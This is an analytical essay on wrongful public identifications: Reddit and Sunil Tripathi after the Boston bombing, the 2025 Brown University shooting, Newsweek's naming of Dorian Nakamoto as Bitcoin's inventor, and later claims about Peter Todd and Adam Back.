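Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised publicly on Monday, April 22, the day before Sunil's body was found. The company had already apologised to the family privately. Martin wrote that activity on the site had "fueled online witch hunts and dangerous speculation", and said he hoped for Sunil's safe return. Rivas (2013), in *Reddit*, reproduces much of the public statement.

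Reddit already banned users from posting personal information. This was one of only five site-wide rules, according to Hern (2013) in *Reddit matures, and apologises*. Martin explained that the company had adopted the ban because attempts to identify people often singled out innocent ones and could ruin their lives. He wrote that the company had hoped the search for the bombers would be different, but "we were wrong."

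The rule failed partly because Tripathi's name and picture were already public. Linking to a news report about a missing student doesn't look like posting personal information. The harmful new claim was that he was a terrorist, and a rule about private details is poorly suited to stopping such accusations.

The rule in r/findbostonbombers was narrower. Its moderator described it as no personal information until confirmation. Its effect depended on what counted as confirmation and who decided. At 3 a.m., many users thought a tweet about a police scanner was enough.

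It also mattered that each subreddit had its own moderators. Martin said in BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* that the main thread naming Tripathi was not in r/findbostonbombers, so closing that forum earlier would not have helped Tripathi. The point is reasonable, though it was convenient for Martin. Even perfect enforcement across Reddit would not have stopped posts on Twitter, where the scanner claim began.

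Moderators removed many posts containing personal information, and Martin thought, perhaps correctly, that the vast majority of people had done the right thing. But a ban on naming people works only if almost everyone obeys it, because one person can publish a name and others can copy it before a moderator removes it.

The subreddit closed within days. When users asked its creator whether the forum had been worth it, he answered, "Not even slightly." He said Reddit's staff had advised making it private or deleting it, while Martin said the volunteer moderators had decided to close it.

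### Brown University, December 2025

A second case, at Tripathi's university, complicates the conclusion many people drew from Boston that online crowds should never investigate crimes. On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine other people. Two days later he killed an MIT professor in Massachusetts. Police released images of a man whose mask covered the lower half of his face, but for days they couldn't identify him.

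On December 15, an account on X posted the name and picture of a Brown student beside a police image of the suspect. Those posts drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to PolitiFact. Other users falsely claimed that police had identified the student, or that his gait matched the gunman's. He had nothing to do with the shooting. O'Brien (2025) reported in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* that the accusations rested on his ethnicity, his perceived political views and a supposed resemblance. The student described an "unimaginable nightmare" of constant death threats.

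Several features of the Boston case recurred: paired photographs, a false claim of police confirmation and an absence treated as suspicious. Brown had taken down web pages that mentioned the student, and prominent accounts treated this as a sign of a cover-up. Digital Journal reported that the university called the removals a safety measure. Hiding an accused person's details is a sensible way to protect them, but it can look like evidence of guilt to people who already believe the accusation.

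Officials also warned that AI-sharpened versions of the police images could cause more misidentifications. An image generator can fill in a masked or blurry face with plausible features, but it can't recover the real ones, so someone who closely resembles the result may only match features the software generated.

Some of the people spreading the accusation had very large audiences, including one account with nearly 4 million followers that questioned the missing web pages. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) describes influencers who face virtually no accountability when they accuse the wrong person. A Brown spokesman warned in NewsNation's *Brown University warns against ‘harmful doxxing’ amid search for gunman* that targeting individuals could do "irrevocable harm".

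Meanwhile, a Reddit user helped to solve the case. Before the shooting, a man police call John noticed a stranger, dressed too lightly for the weather, in the university building where it later took place. John met him again outside, saw him approach a car and confronted him. On December 15, John wrote in Reddit's Providence forum that police should look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental". Other users urged him to contact the FBI, and he said he had.

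*A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (Diaz, 2025) reports that an anonymous tipster alerted investigators to the post on December 16, though Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* reports that they saw it a day later. The post caught their attention because it mentioned a car and Florida plates, which police had not made public. Foster never found this kind of unpublished detail in Jameson's messages.

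Detectives went back to their surveillance video and found a matching Nissan. They also found footage of a man talking to the suspect, and asked the public who he was. The man, John, approached police officers on December 17 and told them his story. Licence plate cameras had recorded the car at least 14 times. Police traced the plate to a rental office in Boston and got the name Claudio Neves Valente, a former Brown graduate student, from the rental records. They found him dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire on December 18.

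John pointed the police to a car, and they traced it to a name through records that no Reddit user could see, so he never needed to know who the man was. If the Nissan had belonged to a tourist, the police would have learned that from the same records.

O'Brien found that harmful accusations were largely absent from Reddit's local forum. Its chief moderator remembered the damage from 2013 and said the forum was wary of witch hunts. This suggests that moderators can help prevent such accusations when one small group controls the main discussion, although X users were accusing the student at the same time.

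### Passing on an observation and publishing a name

A name is usually a conclusion drawn from things people saw, such as a car with Florida plates, and it can be wrong even if every observation is right. The schoolmate was presumably truthful when she said that Suspect 2 looked like Tripathi, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that he was Suspect 2.

Who receives the information also matters a great deal. The FBI wanted names in 2013, but only by phone or through its website. Police can check a name against travel records, phone data or an alibi, and can drop it without the person becoming a public suspect. Forum readers can do almost none of this. Hern compares the FBI's appeal to a wanted poster, which works because many people see the picture and doesn't work any better if their guesses are made public.

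Public guesses can also spoil later evidence, because anyone who has seen a name and a side-by-side picture in a thread becomes a less useful witness.

One Reddit user defended the Boston search to BBC News by saying that innocent people will always be singled out and that police can sort through the leads. This is a good defence of sending leads to the police, but it doesn't justify publishing them, because the police can't control what strangers do to a suspect's family in the meantime.

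After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, volunteers known as the Sedition Hunters tried to identify the rioters. *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) examines a year of the group's tweets, which involved 65,282 users. Members tracked unidentified people by hashtags or FBI reference numbers, and many posts asked anyone who recognised a face to contact the FBI. The paper credits the group with significant contributions to several arrests, and contrasts this with four misidentifications after the Boston bombing.

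The Sedition Hunters had important advantages over the Boston users because they often started with video of someone committing a crime rather than with spectators, and they had months to work instead of one night. The group succeeded, but Yu and colleagues studied what its members discussed and how they were connected, not how often they were wrong.

Private tips can cause problems too. Thousands of bad ones can make a good one hard to find, and US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse complained during the Brown search that speculation might jam the tip lines. John's case also shows why someone might post in public. He said he had told the FBI about the car, but according to police, the Reddit post was what got investigators' attention. Publishing a description of a car is much less dangerous than publishing a name, though it could still have drawn suspicion to another driver of a grey Nissan with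 Florida plates.

The police also sometimes start with the wrong person. Early in the Brown investigation, they detained a military veteran and then released him. News organisations reported his name, and social media users began sharing photographs of a different man with the same name.

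## Newsweek and Dorian Nakamoto (2014)

On March 6, 2014, Newsweek claimed that Dorian Prentice Satoshi Nakamoto, a 64-year-old engineer in California, had invented the digital currency Bitcoin, whose creator was known only as Satoshi Nakamoto. Dorian Nakamoto denied it the same day. Nobody has established who Satoshi is, but few people now believe Newsweek was right. Fortune (2026) calls the story the most notorious misfire in the search for Satoshi, which has since turned to other candidates such as Peter Todd and Adam Back.

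### Satoshi and his coins

In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a nine-page proposal for electronic cash that people could send to one another without a bank. Satoshi released the software in January 2009 and improved it with the help of volunteers. One of them, Gavin Andresen, exchanged messages with Satoshi several times a week for almost a year without hearing his voice. Andresen asked where Satoshi was from and whether the name was real, but Satoshi ignored these questions, and in April 2011 he stopped replying altogether.

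Bitcoin's creator seems not to have touched his fortune. CoinDesk's *One Does Not Simply Find Satoshi Nakamoto* put his holdings at about a million bitcoins, which would have been worth some $665 million on the day Newsweek's story appeared. Newsweek estimated his fortune at $400 million. Bitcoin transactions appear in a public ledger, and people who watched it had not seen him sell any coins.

This makes it dangerous to be called Satoshi. Anyone who learns the private key, a secret number that controls the coins, can transfer them, and no bank can reverse the payment. Someone wrongly identified as Satoshi has no key to hand over, but a robber may think he is refusing to give it up. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?* (2026) noted that criminals had already badly hurt people over bitcoin.

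In September 2014, someone hijacked Satoshi Nakamoto's old email address and wrote from it to a forum administrator, "send me some coins before I hitman you", as The Next Web reported in *Bitcoin creator Satoshi Nakamoto’s old email address appears to have been hacked* (2014). The administrator thought the sender was a troll, but Dorian Nakamoto, whose house had appeared in Newsweek, could not have dismissed such a threat so easily.

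### The name

Newsweek ran the story on the cover of its first print issue in 15 months. The editor, Jim Impoco, listed other publications that had looked for Satoshi and failed, and boasted, "And we found him," according to Fortune (2015).

In *The Face Behind Bitcoin*, Goodman (2014) described searching for people whose real name was Satoshi Nakamoto. She found several, including a menswear designer and a man who had died in 2008, but they didn't seem to fit. Then, in a database of naturalised US citizens, she found a man with a more promising background. She accepted that the name might be a pseudonym, but asked why someone who wanted to be anonymous would choose such a distinctive one.

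The security blog Errata Security (2014) pointed out that Satoshi and Nakamoto are both common names in Japan. Dorian Nakamoto had stopped using Satoshi as his first name in 1973. *Why Dorian Nakamoto Probably Isn't Satoshi*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, objected to Newsweek's statement that his name "really is" Satoshi Nakamoto. The magazine never explained why he would have signed the Bitcoin paper with a name he had given up 35 years earlier.

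The strength of the name as evidence depends heavily on whether the inventor used his real name. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people could have created Bitcoin, and five of them, including Dorian Nakamoto, had the birth name Satoshi Nakamoto. Suppose also that the inventor signed the paper with his birth name. If Dorian Nakamoto was the inventor, the signature had to be "Satoshi Nakamoto". If the inventor was one of the other 999,999 people, the chance of that signature was only about 1 in 250,000. This likelihood ratio of about 250,000 raises the chance that Dorian Nakamoto is the inventor from one in a million to 1 in 5.

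If the inventor made the name up, Dorian Nakamoto would be no more likely than any other secretive inventor to choose "Satoshi Nakamoto", with a chance of perhaps 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability that he is the inventor stays at one in a million. It may even fall, because a man in hiding has a good reason to avoid his own name.

Since nobody knows which supposition is right, the overall chance is an average of the two results, weighted by the probability that the name was real.

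| Chance that the inventor used his birth name | Chance that Dorian Nakamoto is the inventor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 0% | 0.0001% |

Goodman's own article included evidence suggesting that the name was a pseudonym. Andresen had told her that Satoshi went to great lengths to protect his anonymity. In CJR's *The Satoshi Paradox* (2014), the financial journalist Felix Salmon noted that almost everyone had accepted the name as a pseudonym until that week. He thought it would take very strong evidence to overturn that belief, and that Goodman's question about the distinctive name didn't come close.

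Goodman's method was also limited because she compared only people named Satoshi Nakamoto. If the name was invented, the right person was almost certainly not among them. MoneyWeek's *Revealed at last, the man behind bitcoin… or is it?* records that Goodman nevertheless told The New York Times that the research pointed "to him and only him". Impoco said the magazine had eliminated every other possible person, but at best it had eliminated the other people with the same name.

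### A life that seemed to fit

The rest of Goodman's case came mostly from Dorian Nakamoto's life. He had a physics degree, had done classified engineering work for the military, and apparently had not held a steady job since 2001. His relatives described him as brilliant, secretive and suspicious of government.

Dorian Nakamoto's classified work suggests that he could keep a secret, but it is little evidence that he could have invented Bitcoin. In a mock edit of the article, Priceonomics remarked that he could have been a file clerk. The inventor also had to know cryptography. Princeton CITP compared the problem to finding the author of a novel written in fluent Hungarian, where the first step should be to ask whether a candidate knows Hungarian. Newsweek offered no evidence that Dorian Nakamoto knew any cryptography. He might have learned it on a secret project, but so might any other engineer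 who had worked on one.

Dorian Nakamoto's youngest brother told Goodman, "He'll deny everything. He'll never admit to starting Bitcoin." But the brothers didn't get along and seldom spoke, and Goodman herself was not at all sure that the youngest knew whether Dorian had started Bitcoin. When Dorian denied it, the prediction seemed to have come true, although an uninvolved man would have denied it too.

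The eldest son was more doubtful, telling Goodman that Satoshi's messages were more concise and refined than his father's. This was better evidence than the family's general belief that Dorian Nakamoto was brilliant, because he was comparing Satoshi's writing with that of someone he knew well.

Goodman thought the most compelling parallel between the two men was their skills and the timing of their work. Satoshi had spent years developing Bitcoin, and Dorian Nakamoto had a gap in his employment that began in 2001. But Satoshi had written that he started in 2007, according to *The Newsweek Credibility Matrix*, an item-by-item critique posted soon after the story. The gap also lasted more than ten years, so almost any two-year project would fit within it.

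She also connected Satoshi's long silence with Dorian Nakamoto's poor health. Dorian later said he had an operation in October 2012 and a serious illness in October 2013, both at least 18 months after Satoshi stopped answering Andresen. He may have been ill before the operation, but the dates fit Satoshi's silence much less well than she implied.

Dorian Nakamoto's finances didn't match Satoshi's wealth. He had lost a home to foreclosure, and his relatives said that he and they could really use the money. Goodman's article offered two possible reasons why he hadn't touched the fortune: he wanted to avoid attention, or he had lost his keys. Either could be true of Satoshi, but Newsweek's identification depended on one of them to explain why a man with a fortune was short of money.

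The blogger behind Errata Security built a similar case against himself to show how easily one can be built. He had a brother in Japan, had left his job about two years before Bitcoin appeared, and was a libertarian with a long career in computer security. His family would also have called him weird and private. He thought at least 10,000 people were more likely than he was to be Bitcoin's creator.

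More coincidences turned up after the story came out. For example, Blockworks' *Celebrating Dorian Nakamoto, the Satoshi who wasn’t* notes that Dorian Nakamoto lived near one of the first people to use Bitcoin. But people noticed this only once they had his name.

### Two ways of writing

Goodman also thought Dorian Nakamoto wrote like Satoshi. The Bitcoin paper had double spaces after full stops, as Dorian Nakamoto's writing did, and she claimed that writing under both names could switch erratically between upper and lower case. Satoshi also mixed British and American spellings, and Dorian Nakamoto's wife said her husband did the same.

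Double spacing is a common habit, especially among people who learned to type long ago. It also wasn't clear that the paper used double spacing. In *Dorian Nakamoto’s denial blows up Newsweek’s bitcoin ‘scoop’* (2014), the Los Angeles Times objected that the published version was not a typescript.

The *Matrix* quantitatively compared 13 letters, reviews and posts linked to Dorian Nakamoto with 539 forum posts by Satoshi.

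| Habit | Dorian Nakamoto | Satoshi |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalises "I" | 13 of 32 times | 282 of 282 times |
| Capitalises the first letter after a full stop | 20 of 57 times | 1,216 of 1,282 times |
| Uses two or more exclamation marks together | 4 times | never |

These figures contradict Goodman's description of Satoshi's capital letters, and she could have counted the capitals before publication. They are weaker evidence on whether one man could have written both sets of texts. People write more carefully about their own software than about a razor they bought online, and 13 short texts are a small sample. The two capitalization habits are also not independent evidence.

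Some of the critique's other arguments are weak, and the critic collected mismatches much as Goodman had collected matches. The critique cites the spaces in "12 - 15 shaves" as evidence, though Dorian Nakamoto had written only one such range. It also treats "sweet" and "kinda" as unlikely words for a 64-year-old who grew up speaking Japanese, but he had lived in the United States since he was about ten.

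Salmon quoted a letter by Dorian Nakamoto about a proposed railway, full of misspellings and tangled grammar, and contrasted it with the smooth English of the Bitcoin paper. The difference is hard to explain if Dorian Nakamoto was Satoshi, because a clumsy writer can't become fluent just by deciding to. He would have to be a fluent writer who was already writing bad English in product reviews and letters years before anyone suspected him, either from extreme carelessness or as a disguise. Salmon found it glaring that Goodman had noticed the spaces between sentences but said nothing about the difference in fluency.

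### "I am no longer involved in that"

The article depended heavily on a short conversation on February 20, 2014. Dorian Nakamoto had stopped answering Goodman's emails when she asked about Bitcoin, so she went to his home. Someone there called the sheriff's department to report that an unknown woman had been knocking and sitting on the porch for an hour, and two deputies came. Goodman told them that she wanted to ask about Bitcoin and that Dorian Nakamoto was Satoshi Nakamoto. According to Goodman, he then said, "I am no longer involved in that and I cannot discuss it," and added that other people were now in charge of it.

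The deputies later agreed that the published quotations were accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deputies* (2014), which also reports that Nakamoto disputed only the meaning of the words. But when Nakashima asked him whether he had said them, for the Associated Press article *Man denies he's bitcoin creator* (2014), he answered "no". He then explained that he had meant he was no longer in engineering, and that engineers sign contracts forbidding them to discuss their work.

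In a 2015 interview for Bitcoin Magazine's *How the Hunt for Satoshi Turned Dorian Nakamoto's Life Upside Down*, Nakamoto said he had thought the question was about confidential work he had done for a bank. This better explains his remark about other people being in charge than his first account did. The two accounts differ but are compatible. The interviewer found it unclear why he had connected Bitcoin with the bank.

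Another difficulty with Nakamoto's explanation is that, by his own account, his son had mentioned Bitcoin to him a few days before the visit. Goodman also wrote that one of the deputies used the word in front of him. But Nakamoto kept calling it "Bitcom" when he spoke to the Associated Press, and a flustered man who barely knew the word could easily have misunderstood what "that" referred to. Goodman told the Associated Press there had been "no confusion whatsoever".

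The deputies could confirm Nakamoto's words, but not what question he thought he was answering. Priceonomics asked what Goodman's preceding question had been, which she didn't include in her article. A direct question, such as whether he had written the 2008 paper, would have made his answer much easier to interpret.

The sentence was still evidence. Suppose the inventor had a 1 in 10 chance of saying something like it, and an uninvolved engineer had a 1 in 200 chance. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 20. If there was a 5% chance that the name was real, the sentence would raise the chance that Newsweek had the right man from 1% to about 17%. The difference in the writing would then lower it.

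Salmon was less sceptical. The day after publication, he put the chance that Newsweek had the right man between 10% and 90%, and thought it reasonable to believe the story but not to be certain of it. He was puzzled that both possibilities seemed to require a series of unlikely events, but Goodman had spent two months looking for coincidences, which made finding some less surprising. Even at 90%, there would have been a 10% chance that publishing the story would send the press to the wrong man's home.

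### The siege

*Enigmatic bitcoin creator Nakamoto found* (2014) reported that Newsweek printed pictures of Dorian Nakamoto, his house and his car. Phone calls poured in on the morning of publication, and by mid-morning a dozen reporters were waiting outside. Sheriff's officials sent a car past every few hours to check for trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2014).

Shortly after noon, Nakamoto came out and said he would speak to one reporter and wanted a free lunch. He left with Nakashima, and other journalists chased their car across Los Angeles, posting about it under the tag #bitcoincarchase. When the two men reached the Associated Press offices, a Los Angeles Times reporter threw herself into the lift with them, according to Vice.

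In a two-hour interview, Dorian Nakamoto repeatedly said that he had nothing to do with Bitcoin. He confirmed many of the biographical details in Newsweek's story, which reasonably supported Goodman's reporting but not her conclusion. As he read the private information about himself, including his medical history and quotations from his children, he kept saying "oh jeez".

The interview helped Dorian Nakamoto by giving readers a detailed denial within hours and letting them hear how he spoke, but he had to give up an afternoon and discuss his life with a stranger. The Tripathi family could not arrange a similar interview because the accused man was missing.

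On March 17, Nakamoto's lawyer released a letter from him, according to *Dorian Nakamoto denies Newsweek Bitcoin claims* (2014). In it he "unconditionally" denied the story and said he had never worked on cryptography or alternative currencies. He wrote that he had cancelled his internet service in 2013 because he was short of money, and that the article had harmed his prospects of finding work and caused stress for his elderly mother and the rest of his family.

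The lost work is hard to measure because, by his own account, Nakamoto had not found steady work as an engineer or programmer for ten years. But the claim is plausible. He told Bitcoin Magazine that employers on secret projects look for discretion and worry that debts might tempt an engineer to sell information. Newsweek had made him famous and described his money troubles, and he said companies had effectively "blacklisted" him.

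### A denial from Satoshi's account

Hours after the story appeared, someone used Satoshi's old account to post "I am not Dorian Nakamoto" on the P2P Foundation's forum, where Satoshi had announced Bitcoin in 2009. The forum's creator said that the account's registered email address was the one on the original Bitcoin paper (P2P Foundation, 2014). He guessed that the account was probably Satoshi's, but he knew of no way to prove who had written the new post.

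The evidence that the post was genuine looked weaker in September, when a hacker took over the email address and used the forum account. McMillan reports in *Satoshi Nakamoto’s account hacked?* that the hacker produced part of an email that the administrator of another forum had sent to Satoshi in March. The administrator thought the hacker had either been in the account since March or broken in later and found old messages there.

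Opinions still differ on whether the hacker wrote the post. The archive that preserves the thread, *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, says there is no clear indication that the account was compromised in March, but Blockworks' *Living history* attributes the post to the hacker.

Satoshi could have shown that he wrote the post by signing it with a cryptographic key known to be his. Even that would not have settled the matter, because if Dorian Nakamoto was Satoshi, he would have had every reason to post the same sentence. The denial was useful mainly because it gave people who already doubted Newsweek something easy to share.

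### Newsweek's defence

Newsweek defended the story in a statement on March 7, saying that Goodman had worked to its usual high standards and that the facts "point toward" Dorian Nakamoto's role in founding Bitcoin. This was noticeably weaker than claiming to have found Bitcoin's founder. Poynter (2014) reported that Impoco, asked whether he stood by the story, said yes twice.

Newsweek argued that potential Bitcoin investors had an interest in knowing who had started it. This is reasonable, because someone with a million coins could move the market by selling them. But investors gain nothing from the wrong name, and Newsweek could have identified the right person without publishing a picture of his house. Goodman wrote on Twitter that showing how humbly Nakamoto lived was "both telling and inspiring". Newsweek's statement also encouraged everyone to respect the privacy of the people involved,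 a day after the magazine had published Nakamoto's medical history.

A second article in CJR called the story an editing problem rather than a reporting problem, and noted that the text was more cautious than its presentation. Goodman had written, for instance, that Dorian Nakamoto "appeared to be" the father of Bitcoin, but this caution could do little to offset a cover that presented him as the face behind the currency.

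Salmon and Priceonomics thought Newsweek should have presented the idea as a theory. That would have been more honest, but it might not have spared Dorian Nakamoto much. The Reddit post about Sunil Tripathi was similarly tentative, with a question mark in its title. Reporters would probably still have wanted to ask a man called Satoshi Nakamoto whether he had invented Bitcoin. Newsweek could have protected him by leaving him out until it had better evidence, such as a document or a witness linking him to the project.

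### Two thousand donors

Within a week of the story, the Bitcoin advocate Andreas Antonopoulos had started a collection for Dorian Nakamoto as a "sorry for what happened to you". Donors sent more than 49 bitcoins over two months, worth about $30,000 at the time, according to Blockworks. In an April video described by Beaujon (2014), Dorian Nakamoto said that 2,000 people had given money, an average of about $15 each. He thanked them and said that Bitcoin's creator would never have used his real name.

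People were kind to Nakamoto partly because of what Newsweek had accused him of. Reddit users thought Tripathi had bombed a crowd, whereas Bitcoin users admired the inventor of Bitcoin. Many of them also believed that Satoshi had a right to remain anonymous, so they could be angry with Newsweek whether or not it had identified the right person. They knew enough about Bitcoin to find the flaws in the story quickly, and they could see a bewildered older man trying to get through a crowd of cameras.

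Some of the anger turned on Goodman. Newsweek complained of personal attacks on her character, which did nothing for Dorian Nakamoto.

It isn't clear how much Nakamoto eventually made from the donations. Protos' *Newsweek doxxed Dorian Nakamoto as Satoshi and made him millions* claims that he kept all of the bitcoins he received in 2014 as their value rose sharply. But according to Blockworks, the ledger shows that almost a third of them went to an exchange starting in June 2014 and the rest in 2017. People often send coins to an exchange to sell them, but the transfers alone don't prove that he did, and he said in 2015 that he hadn't sold any.

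The money could not make his medical history private again or restore his standing with employers. A year and a half after the story, there was still a note under his doorbell to keep reporters away. Bitcoin users put his face on T-shirts and in jokes, mostly with affection. In 2024, Protos found that his face still dominated image searches for Satoshi Nakamoto. An artist who had befriended him told Blockworks in 2025 that Dorian Nakamoto was trying to avoid publicity.

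The donations also created a risk for Nakamoto. Newsweek had wrongly suggested that he owned a fortune in bitcoin, and the location of his home was publicly known. Supporters who meant to help him made the suggestion partly true by sending donations to a Bitcoin address beginning with "1Dorian". Anyone could look up the balance, and later headlines called him a millionaire.

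## Later candidates for Bitcoin's inventor: Peter Todd and Adam Back (2024–2026)

Ten years after Newsweek named Dorian Nakamoto, an HBO documentary claimed that Satoshi was Peter Todd, a Canadian software developer. In April 2026 The New York Times named Adam Back, a British cryptographer. Both men deny being Satoshi. The evidence for Todd was thin, and few people accept it. The case for Back is much stronger but disputed, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

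### A correction on a forum

Cullen Hoback's film *Money Electric: The Bitcoin Mystery* came out on October 8, 2024. Its main clue was a 2010 reply on the Bitcointalk forum in which Todd corrected Satoshi on a technical point. Hoback thought the reply was Satoshi finishing his own thought from the wrong account. The Block's *Former Bitcoin developer points out missing detail undermining HBO's claim* (2024) lists the supporting clues. Both accounts went quiet for some days afterwards, and Todd later built the feature they had been discussing. Both accounts also used British or Canadian spellings, and Satoshi posted heavily at weekends, which would fit a student but also anyone with a job.

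Todd told CNN that he had only been pointing out a small mistake. The forum let users edit their posts, so Satoshi could have corrected his own. In *‘I am not Satoshi Nakamoto’*, Sarlin, who interviewed Hoback for CNN, also noticed that the reply contained asterisks, which Todd used elsewhere but Sarlin did not find in Satoshi's posts. Hoback answered that Todd might have edited the reply later. Hoback's own main point against the theory was that Todd had never deleted such an incriminating post, but Hoback attributed this to Todd's love of game theory. Since Hoback could explain away both points, it is hard to see what Todd could have done that would have counted in his favour.

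Within hours of the broadcast, Gregory Maxwell, a former Bitcoin developer, pointed out that Todd's account had been called "retep" in 2010. The name is "Peter" backwards, but it didn't obviously identify Todd. If Satoshi had posted from the account by accident, he could have abandoned it, but Todd later had it renamed to his legal name.

Todd also supported his denial with evidence that others could check, showing WIRED photographs of himself skiing and exploring caves at times when Satoshi was writing on the forum. Roberts (2024) had already called the claim wrong on the night the film aired, in *HBO doc reveals Bitcoin creator is Peter Todd*.

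Hoback told CNN that Todd's reaction when confronted was in some ways more telling than the evidence. He also considered it significant that Todd was the only interviewee who claimed to be Satoshi. But "I'm Satoshi" is an old joke among Bitcoin users, as Xataka On's *A Documentary Claimed Canadian Developer Peter Todd Was Satoshi Nakamoto* explains.

### What Todd said about his safety

Todd said the film had put his life in danger, because many people believe that Satoshi controls a fortune in bitcoin. He told WIRED that his inbox had filled with messages, at that point mostly from people asking for money (*Peter Todd Was ‘Unmasked’ As Bitcoin Creator Satoshi Nakamoto*, 2024). WIRED also reported that he had gone into hiding. The next day, Todd called that exaggerated and pointed to a picture of himself speaking at a conference, according to CoinDesk (2024).

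The film frightened other people before the public knew whom it would name. Gamblers on the prediction site Polymarket had traded more than $44 million on who it would be, and Todd wasn't among their candidates. One of the favourites was Len Sassaman, a software engineer who died in 2011. A friend in law enforcement had advised his widow to shelter in a police station if she felt unsafe. She told WIRED that when the film named Todd, she was relieved for her family but sorry for him.

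### From one suspect to the next

John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, watched the film and found its conclusion unconvincing. But he noticed that when Hoback mentioned Back as a suspect, Back tensed up, denied it and asked to keep the conversation off the record. Carreyrou and Freedman (2026), in *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*, describe Back's eyes as shifty and his manner as fishy. Two journalists had now studied men's behavior in the same film and suspected different men. An uninvolved person also has good reason to tense up when someone suggests on camera that he is one of the richest people in the world.

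Carreyrou then read Satoshi's writings and listed more than a hundred distinctive words and phrases. He searched for them in the X posts of the dozen or so people most often suspected, and found that Back had used nearly all of them. Carreyrou admits that this wasn't scientific, since some suspects had no account on X. He did at least make the list before checking it against Back's writing, which he did not do for some of the later tests.

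### The evidence that isn't about style

Back's own messages to the Cypherpunks mailing list in the 1990s are the best evidence for the theory. Programmers and privacy activists used the list to discuss how cryptography could protect people from governments. In April and May 1997, Back proposed electronic cash with five properties that later became central to Bitcoin: it would be private, spread across many computers, limited in supply, independent of any trusted person or bank, and open to public verification.

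In December 1998 another member, Wei Dai, proposed a currency called b-money. Back suggested creating its coins with Hashcash, a system he had invented to deter spammers by making their computers do time-consuming calculations. Satoshi combined the same two ideas ten years later. Back also proposed making coins harder to produce over time, and using public timestamps to stop people from spending the same coin twice. He defended the electricity such a system would use by comparing it with the cost of ordinary banking, as Satoshi later did.

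The timing is also suggestive. Back had joined nearly every discussion of electronic money on the lists for over a decade, but Carreyrou found no public comment from him about Bitcoin until June 2011, six weeks after Satoshi disappeared. Back had said on a podcast that he took part in the first discussion of Bitcoin in 2008, but Carreyrou found no trace of that. Back joined Bitcointalk on April 17, 2013, the day a researcher published an estimate of Satoshi's fortune.

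Some emails that seem to clear Back contain an inconsistency. They show Satoshi writing to him in August 2008 to check a reference to Hashcash, and apparently learning about b-money from his reply. But Back's Hashcash paper already discussed b-money, so anyone who had read it would have known about it. Back agrees that this is inconsistent, and has suggested that Satoshi feigned ignorance to avoid giving himself away. Carreyrou suspects that Back wrote both sides of the exchange. He asked for the metadata, which records where an email came from and when, but Back never supplied it. But Back had produced the emails for a 2024 trial in London, where he gave evidence under oath according to Bitcoin Institute (2026), so if Carreyrou is right, Back also misled a court.

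This is a serious case, and it shows that Back had the knowledge, the politics and most of the design. But his messages were public, and Satoshi cited both Hashcash and b-money, so a careful reader of the same lists could have combined them too. Back's long silence is harder to explain this way. He told Carreyrou he had been busy with work. The silence is stronger evidence if few other regulars ignored Bitcoin in those years, but Carreyrou doesn't say how many did.

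### From 34,000 writers to one

To test his theory, Carreyrou enlisted Dylan Freedman, a journalist on the Times's artificial-intelligence team. They merged the archives of three mailing lists, on which more than 34,000 users had posted between 1992 and October 30, 2008, the day before Satoshi announced Bitcoin. They dropped everyone with fewer than 10 posts, which left 1,615 people, and then everyone who had never discussed digital money, which left 620. The often-quoted figure of 134,308 posts covers only those 620 people, not the whole archive.

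Carreyrou and Freedman then kept only the writers who shared certain habits with Satoshi. *The NYT Investigation* (2026), an anonymous critique from Who Wrote Bitcoin, gives the count after each step. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Habit the writer had to share | Writers left | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes puts two spaces between sentences | 562 | 91% |
| Uses British spellings | 434 | 77% |
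| Confuses "its" and "it's" | 114 | 26% |
| Ends sentences with "also" | 56 | 49% |
| Writes "bugfix" as one word, "half way" and "down side" as two | 20 | 36% |
| Shares Satoshi's hyphens, or lack of them, in phrases such as "file sharing" | 8 | 40% |
| Switches between "e-mail" and "email", "cheque" and "check", and two spellings of "optimize" | 1 | 13% |

Newsweek had treated double spaces as evidence that Dorian Nakamoto was Bitcoin's inventor, but the first row shows that 91% of the people in this pool passed the same test.

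The exclusions made before the table matter more than those in it. The 10-post minimum removed about 95% of users. Many were spammers, but a secretive inventor might well have read the lists for years and posted rarely, or under several names. If Satoshi was among the removed users, or on none of the three lists, the procedure could only find someone who resembled him.

### Filters chosen with Back in view

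Carreyrou found these habits by reading Satoshi's texts several times, along with more than a thousand of Back's posts, and noting what the two had in common, so Back was bound to match Satoshi well on them. *Who Wrote Bitcoin* calls the procedure circular but adds that this doesn't make the result wrong.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Satoshi has 100 writing habits, and each of the 620 writers independently has a 1 in 2 chance of sharing any one of them. An uninvolved writer will share about 50. If an investigator picks 14 of those 50 as filters, that writer passes them all, while each of the others has a 1 in 16,384 chance of passing. There is a 96% chance that the filters eliminate everyone else. The investigator would have the same chance of singling out any of the other 619 writers by choosing a different 14 habits.

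If the investigator had instead picked 14 of Satoshi's habits without looking at any candidate, an uninvolved writer's chance of matching all of them would also be 1 in 16,384. It would then be impressive if only one candidate passed. The filters are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the investigator chose them before or after looking at a candidate.

Such a list tends to omit habits that count against the favoured candidate. For example, Carreyrou acknowledges that Back rambled and made many typing errors on the mailing lists, whereas Satoshi wrote crisply and made few. None of the filters tests for these differences.

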